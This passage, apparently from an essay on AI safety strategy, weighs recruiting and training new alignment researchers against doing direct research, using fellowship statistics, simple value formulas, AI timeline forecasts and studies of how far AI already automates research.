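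An article in Discover objects that many PhD graduates don't want to be professors, so the ideal reproduction number is higher than 1, perhaps much higher. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues mention this but don't estimate how many graduates don't want to be professors. An engineer who goes into industry has usually not wasted the degree, but someone who trains in alignment and then can't find a way to work on it may have wasted more, at least from the field's point of view.

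Both studies assume a constant number of posts, and AI safety is growing fast. Allowing for growth gives

share of graduates who find posts = (1 + career length × growth rate) ÷ reproduction number

With a 20-year career and a reproduction number of 8, the share is 12.5% if the number of posts doesn't grow, 25% if it grows by 5% a year, and 75% if it grows by 25% a year. A training program could therefore place most of its graduates for years, then place a much smaller share when the field's growth slows, even if its teaching does not get worse.

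This should make us cautious about the figure that 80% of MATS alumni work in safety. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A mentor who takes an average share of fellows in two cohorts a year would train 12 in five years. The field can absorb them while it grows by a quarter every year, because most of them don't need to wait for anyone to retire.

### Many applicants and empty posts

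Fellowships have plenty of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 126 offers for summer 2026, one for every 17 applicants. Applicants could choose several tracks. The track for experiments on models had 16 applicants per offer, theory had 19, policy and strategy had 26, and computing infrastructure had 46, though the last figure is based on only six offers.

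The number of applicants a program rejects is a poor guide to the number of suitable people it rejects. Mentors interviewed or tested 519 applicants and thought 189 were good enough to rank. The program could therefore have accepted 50% more people using only applicants whom at least one mentor had ranked, but accepting twice as many would have meant taking some whom no mentor had ranked.

MATS (2026) is using some of this room by moving from two cohorts a year to three. According to a reply in the discussion of *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, Pivotal, a research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The commenter guesses that the weakest person admitted was about as good as before. The best applicants had probably improved. If the guess is right, Pivotal more than doubled in size with no fall in the quality of its marginal fellow, which would support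 the case for further growth.

Graduates then have to find jobs. About 2,000 people will train as research fellows in 2026, while McAleese's count and growth rate imply that the field adds 126 technical posts a year. Even if the true number of new posts is four times as high, there are about four fellows for each. Some fellows already have jobs, some do more than one fellowship, and some will replace people who leave, so the odds are better than these figures imply. The shortage of posts still suggests that training another junior researcher adds less than it did when programs were small.

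Employers nevertheless leave posts empty for months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 leaders and recruiters already in it. One organisation received 670 applications for a special-projects post. A hiring manager said each round produced at least 20 candidates who looked qualified to advance. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

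One explanation is that employers are too cautious. Several applicants said organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that there is very little time. Another is that many applicants look suitable but aren't. One organisation found that people with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well. Most of the applicants in the study came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so the study probably included few people who had found work easily.

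If employers are too cautious, a recruiter who sends them another hundred applicants only lengthens the queue. Better ways to judge applicants would help more. Employers told Teichman they would value standard written evaluations from mentors. Some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a full fellowship does.

People often say the field is especially short of generalists, meaning people who can manage staff, run programs or start organisations. The post with 670 applicants was a generalist one, so the field isn't short of people who want such work. Employers seem to want people who are experienced and familiar with AI safety, and few programs train them. Most participants in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains leaders of student groups, have gone on to research roles, although 80,000 Hours thinks their experience suits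 them to field-building.

Field-building organisations are also about to compete harder for the same people. *Recruiting Lead* (2026), a MATS job advertisement, describes a plan to double the organisation's team and fill more than 40 roles a year. A commenter on Bergal's post thought able people avoid this work because it doesn't feel like a real career. The commenter proposed that funders promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, to anyone who tries to start a field-building project, fails and can't find another decent job. The promise might cost little, since most such people would soon find work.

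### Falling averages and falling margins

A program's average results can get worse for years while the value of one more field-builder stays the same. In an invented example, the first 20 field-builders each add five people a year, and each one after them adds two.

| Field-builders | People added per year | Average per field-builder | Added by each of the last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 5 |
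| 40 | 140 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 60 | 180 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 80 | 220 | 2.8 | 2 |

Between 40 and 80 field-builders, the average value per field-builder falls by a fifth, even though the eightieth is as useful as the fortieth. Anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly think that returns were still diminishing. More often, people make the opposite mistake and overestimate the next job by assuming it is worth the average. At 40 field-builders, the average is 3.5, nearly twice the value of the next job.

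A lower marginal return to field-building doesn't settle the choice, because the return to research may have changed too. Bergal estimated in 2021 that field-building grants were perhaps ten times as valuable as technical ones, but gives no current figure. If the ratio was 10 and technical grants have since tripled in value, it would now be about 3, even if the value of field-building grants hasn't changed.

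Bergal can therefore consistently hold that the gap has narrowed and that field-building is still "massively underrated relative to its impact". Underrated here means that too few people want to do the work, given how much good it does, and this could be true whether the ratio is 10 or 2.

The comparison is also between two teams of grantmakers, each choosing the best proposals it receives. A grantmaker with 20 proposals and money for five can fund the best five, but a new graduate's only offer may be from the twelfth-best program. Bergal's ratio could be right for grants but much too high for that graduate.

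The crowd of research fellows and the shortage of people to manage them are reasons to doubt that field-building still has an advantage. Bergal can point to programs that have grown without an obvious fall in quality, and to field-building posts that attract few good candidates. The evidence for doubt is mostly about adding junior researchers, while Bergal recommends that able people found or help lead field-building organisations. The marginal return could have fallen sharply for another introductory course but hardly at all for a program that produces managers.

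## What automated research does to the comparison

A recruit's value depends on how many years of research they will do. AI systems now do some of that research, with or without people directing them, and this automated research labour shortens the time in which a recruit is useful. AI may even overtake some recruits before they contribute anything. But it can also help newcomers learn faster, and someone who directs AI well may achieve far more than they could alone. So the prospect that AI will soon do the research doesn't by itself favour either field-building or direct research.

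### Fewer useful years

An invented example helps to compare these effects. Suppose three months of recruiting gives you a 30% chance of adding a researcher who is half as productive as you and starts contributing a year from now. If AI takes over the research in T years, then

multiplier = (0.3 × 0.5 × (T − 1)) ÷ 0.25 = 0.6 × (T − 1)

Recruiting breaks even when T is about 2.7 years, and the multiplier reaches 2.4 when T is five years. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

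| Case | Break-even T | Multiplier at 2 years | At 5 years | At 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 years | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| The recruit starts after three months | 1.9 years | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| AI overtakes half of recruits before they contribute | 4.3 years | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| AI doubles what the recruit produces | 1.8 years | 1.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |

Estimates of T vary widely. Patel (2026), a podcast host who covers AI, expects in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

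In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, as giving a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

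All three forecasts are of AI that surpasses people in every area. AI may take over alignment research sooner, so these dates are probably late estimates of T, but they can still be used in the example. Suppose each forecaster's early date is correct with the stated probability, and otherwise there are ten years left.

| Forecast | Chance of an early deadline | Average multiplier | Extra weight on early research at which the choices tie |
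|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 in 3, in one year | 3.6 | 9 times |
| Kokotajlo | 1 in 2, in two years | 3.0 | 11 times |
| Erdil | 1 in 5, in two years | 4.4 | 44 times |

On average, recruiting wins under all three, because the recruit does so much if the deadline is ten years away. But this counts an hour of research equally in every future. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem and each hour may matter more. The last column shows how much more it would have to matter for research to draw level. For Kokotajlo's forecast, the weight w solves

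(0.5 × w × 0.6 + 0.5 × 5.4) ÷ (0.5 × w + 0.5) = 1

which gives w = 11. This number depends heavily on the later date. If the alternative to two years is five years instead of ten, w falls to 3.5.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late. Ord doesn't say how large the extra value is, but anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's odds needs to give current direct work a weight of only somewhere between 3.5 and 11 to prefer research.

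### Faster training

AI can shorten the year that the recruit in the example spends getting ready. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter argued that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, especially now that models can fill gaps in a newcomer's knowledge. Another said that even high-school students sometimes do useful work in under a year.

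If the recruit starts after three months instead of twelve, the multiplier rises by 0.45 regardless of the deadline. This increase nearly doubles the multiplier when two years remain, but raises it by less than 10% when ten years remain. People who expect AI soon therefore have the most to gain from short, intensive training.

Automating research may also produce worse researchers. Ord told Wiblin that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves. A beginner who hands over most of a first project could finish it quickly and learn little.

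Suppose recruits who train for three months end up 40% as productive as you, while those who train for a year reach 50%. The shorter training is then better only if fewer than four years remain. With five years left, the multipliers are 2.3 and 2.4, so the choice hardly matters. An organiser would have to be very sure of the deadline, or of how much people learn, before rebuilding a good course around either.

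### Recruits whom AI overtakes

The harshest objection to recruiting now is that many newcomers will never be useful researchers. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the next year's newcomers would never catch up with AI because they were below "intelligence escape velocity", meaning that they improve more slowly than AI does. The commenter thought field-builders should already be giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

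If that guess is right, the multiplier in the example halves, and recruiting breaks even only when 4.3 years remain. Recruiting people who already have research experience would avoid some of the loss.

The best evidence on how fast AI is catching up comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested whether models can choose good experiments. Its eight open-ended machine-learning tasks include making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI wrote the code and ran it, and the first model used the results to choose the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

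Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time on average, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with a human expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

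This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Forecasts of when AI will overtake newcomers therefore differ greatly depending on which measure is closer to research ability.

Suppose AI's research ability doubles every d years, and AI will match you in T years. It will match someone half as able as you d years sooner. The recruit's useful career therefore ends at T − d, and

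multiplier = 0.6 × (T − d − 1)

Break-even rises from 2.7 years to 2.9 if AI ability doubles every three months, and to 3.9 if it doubles every 14.6 months. For a given T, newcomers are therefore at less of a disadvantage relative to experts when AI improves quickly, because AI that passes newcomers will soon pass experts too. The escape-velocity objection to recruiting is then largely an objection to any long research career. It is stronger when AI improves slowly enough that experts stay useful for years after newcomers stop being useful.

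The formula assumes that people stop contributing once AI is better than they are, but a weaker researcher can still add something when computing power is scarce. People also contribute in ways other than research. Another commenter replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the situation and from building tools or deploying AI in ways that help governments and companies coordinate. The commenter added that most alignment work is useless, as is most work in any field.

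The first commenter conceded that the objection is much weaker for policy and communications. But they still thought that someone who can't contribute to research will have trouble finding mentors and collaborators, since the mentors gain nothing from working with them. They also expected that an AI agent could soon replace a newcomer without enough background in AI safety, even in a job managing other agents.

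I think the reply succeeds as a defence of field-building in general. But if research accounts for very little of the impact, organisers can't justify a program by counting researchers, and most of the existing evidence consists of such counts. An organiser who accepts the reply should recruit different people and measure different results.

### People who direct AI

AI can also raise a recruit's value by multiplying what each person achieves. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled the total output of an Anthropic researcher. Research output has grown much less than code output because coding is only part of the job. Kwa assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the older code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree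 with the conclusion.

In the example, doubling the recruit's output lowers break-even to 1.8 years. This holds only if the doubling comes after the three months you spend recruiting. If AI has already doubled your own output, you also give up twice as much research, and the multiplier goes back to 0.6 × (T − 1). A recruit's value rises with further growth in what people can do with AI, not with past growth.

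METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers evidence that such growth is continuing, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

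Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for them, and Tadepalli thinks that counting this extra power separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

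Doubling labour alone then raises progress by 46% rather than 100%. If alignment experiments work the same way, a recruit who brings ideas but no computing power adds only about half as much as one would estimate by counting researchers. The same applies to a researcher who shares that limited computing power, so this need not favour research over recruiting. But it does give training programs a reason to care where their graduates will work.

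Who benefits from AI may depend on access to computing power. Patel reports that over the summer of 2026, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 per person per day. Over 250 working days a year, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. Few nonprofits could afford that for each new researcher. So the recruits who gain most from AI may be the ones who join AI companies, and critics of field-building are most suspicious of those placements.

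METR measured progress in making AI more capable, not in making it safe. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, T gets shorter without a matching rise in what an alignment recruit can do. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. At that speed, the recruit in the example would start work just as AI took over.

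### When AI does most of the research

Suppose instead that AI does a vast amount of alignment research before the deadline. Human research may then seem pointless, whether you do it yourself or recruit someone else.

A common simplifying assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total research adds the same value. Going from 1,000 years of research to 2,000 is worth as much as going from a million to two million. If people do H years of research in total, AI does the equivalent of A years, and the two are interchangeable, then

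value = log₂(H + A)

value of x extra years ≈ 1.44 × x ÷ (H + A)

If people contribute 10,000 years of research and AI contributes 10 million, an extra year of human research is worth about a thousandth of what it would be worth without AI. With five years left, three months of recruiting in the example still produces 0.6 years of research, compared with 0.25 from spending those months on research directly. Both numbers are divided by the same total, so the multiplier is 2.4 with or without AI.

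Someone who rejects recruiting because they expect AI to soon do a thousand times as much research should discount their own research equally. It might make sense for them to choose policy or security work instead, since AI research doesn't dilute its value in the same way.

The ratio stays the same only if we know how long there is until the deadline. When the date is uncertain, logarithmic returns also determine how much more an hour counts if AI arrives early. If the total stock of alignment research grows by 25% a year, it will be about six times as large in ten years as in two, so an hour counts about six times as much if the deadline is two years away as it does if the deadline is ten years away. Under Kokotajlo's odds, direct research needed a weight of 11 to win, so recruiting still wins. Christiano's one-year deadline gives a weight of 7.5 against the required 9, so recruiting wins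 narrowly.

If AI makes the stock double every year instead, an hour counts 256 times as much with the two-year deadline. Research is then more valuable than recruiting under all three forecasts, even Erdil's. This assumes the recruit's output stays the same while AI's grows. If the recruit directs AI and their output also doubles every year, recruiting is again more valuable, with a multiplier of nearly 5 at Kokotajlo's odds.

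The comparison between field-building and direct research depends much more on whether recruits will direct AI labour or compete with it than on how much AI labour there is.

### Early findings and human judgement

Human and AI research may not be interchangeable. If they aren't, the timing of human work matters, because an early finding could steer what AI does later. For example, a better way to check experiments that made 10 million years of AI research 1% more useful would be worth as much as 100,000 extra years of research. Because returns are logarithmic, a 1% improvement has the same value however much AI research there is.

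This favours people who can produce such a finding before AI developers settle on their methods. An experienced researcher with two years left can start today, while the recruit in the example has only one useful year. But most research has no such influence, and a researcher who expects to have it should be able to name the decision they hope to change.

Before developers rely on AI's alignment research, they also need a way to tell whether it is sound, and they can't simply ask the same AI. If developing that method has to be finished a year before AI takes over the research, the recruit loses another year and break-even rises from 2.7 to 3.7 years.

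Human judgement favours recruiting instead, if AI can't replace it and projects need it at the time. A paper from 2026 can't decide which of a thousand AI-written proposals deserves computing power in 2029, but a person who entered the field in 2026 might. Suppose the output of automated research depends equally on AI labour and on the number of people judging it:

output = √(people × AI labour)

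If 100 people are judging the work, adding one more raises output by about 0.5%, however much AI labour there is. The three months of research you gave up in 2026 would be a tiny part of the total by then.

It is unclear how long projects will need such judgement, and the evidence from alignment research is mixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

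Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, a 2,000-hour working year costs $44,000, roughly half of Arb Research's $80,000 figure for a typical grant for a year of safety research. Funders can now buy AI labour as well as train researchers or pay them.

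But the agents could use a score to check whether each idea had worked, which isn't possible in much alignment research. Their methods also failed to carry over to Anthropic's production models, and people had to steer the agents away from all trying similar ideas. Wen and colleagues say human researchers are still the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Some of the work took place within Anthropic's fellowship for new researchers, so a field-building program helped automate part of the job it trains people for.

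In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude trained models to reduce common failures such as deceiving or flattering users. Its best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This work is closer to what alignment teams do every day, though the agents again had benchmarks to aim at.

Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar dependence on clear scores. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method and left the models to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

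None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an idea with a genuinely new component, and neither did the human experts' submissions, so this result doesn't show a lasting human advantage. Most people and most of the better AI attempts combined existing methods. Experts did have better experimental habits. The strongest measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A model may well learn these habits within a year.

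Another Anthropic test, TASTE, covers the choice of problem. For each of 92 pairs of proposed AI safety experiments, a model has to say which proposal experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The human advantage is less secure than it appears from those figures. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The test therefore measures what researchers conclude together after discussion, and nobody yet knows whether the proposals they preferred would lead to better research. If good judgement comes mostly from discussion, a field gains from having enough informed people to argue with one another, though one more newcomer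 wouldn't necessarily help.

Ord offers another reason why human experience could stay valuable. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compared a newly trained superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company. Ord guessed that AI might take six months to twenty years longer to reach a senior level, depending on the job. It is hard for AI to build relationships or get to know an institution while training in a data centre. Somebody who joins a government AI office in 2027 could therefore still be useful after AI has overtaken them at research. A recruit is probably better off relying on this kind of experience than hoping to have better taste in experiments than AI.

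### Planning for more than one date

Some field-builders are already looking beyond junior researchers. A commenter on Bergal's post reports that a lot of effort is now shifting towards policy researchers, operations staff, managers, recruiters and communicators. The commenter's explanation is that AI safety needs more than researchers, not that AI will replace them, so this is weak evidence that automation caused the shift. Bergal's own list of projects worth starting includes workshops for policymakers and journalists, and programs for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco area. These people already have skills and contacts, so they could contribute sooner than undergraduates. But the list also includes retreats for university students, which fits Bergal's view that most newcomers become useful quickly.

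Dropping all slow projects would be a mistake if the later forecasts are right. Ord lists training promising students in AI safety among the projects that are usually less valuable than quicker options when only the next three years count, but can be very valuable over a longer period. In the example, recruiting is barely ahead at three years, with a multiplier of 1.2, but the multiplier is 5.4 at ten years.

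Ord also points to the field of AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. When Allan Dafoe described it about ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are eager to hire them. Someone who insisted on results within three years would probably not have tried to build it.

A program meant for a later date also has to stay useful as the world changes. Ord warns that by 2035 different companies could be leading AI, and the public might have stopped listening to people who had warned of imminent disaster. A course built around today's models or politicians would then be of little use, while one that taught people to reason about the problem would hold up better. Recruiters who tell students that everything will be decided by 2028 may also find it harder to recruit later if that turns out to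 be wrong.

In Ord's mixed portfolio, different people can prepare for different dates. An excellent researcher could spend the next two years on tests of AI-written alignment research while a good organiser builds a student program, even if they agree on the odds of each date. The danger is that everyone makes the same bet. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and started betting on it, but admits that this is hard to tell without seeing all their work.
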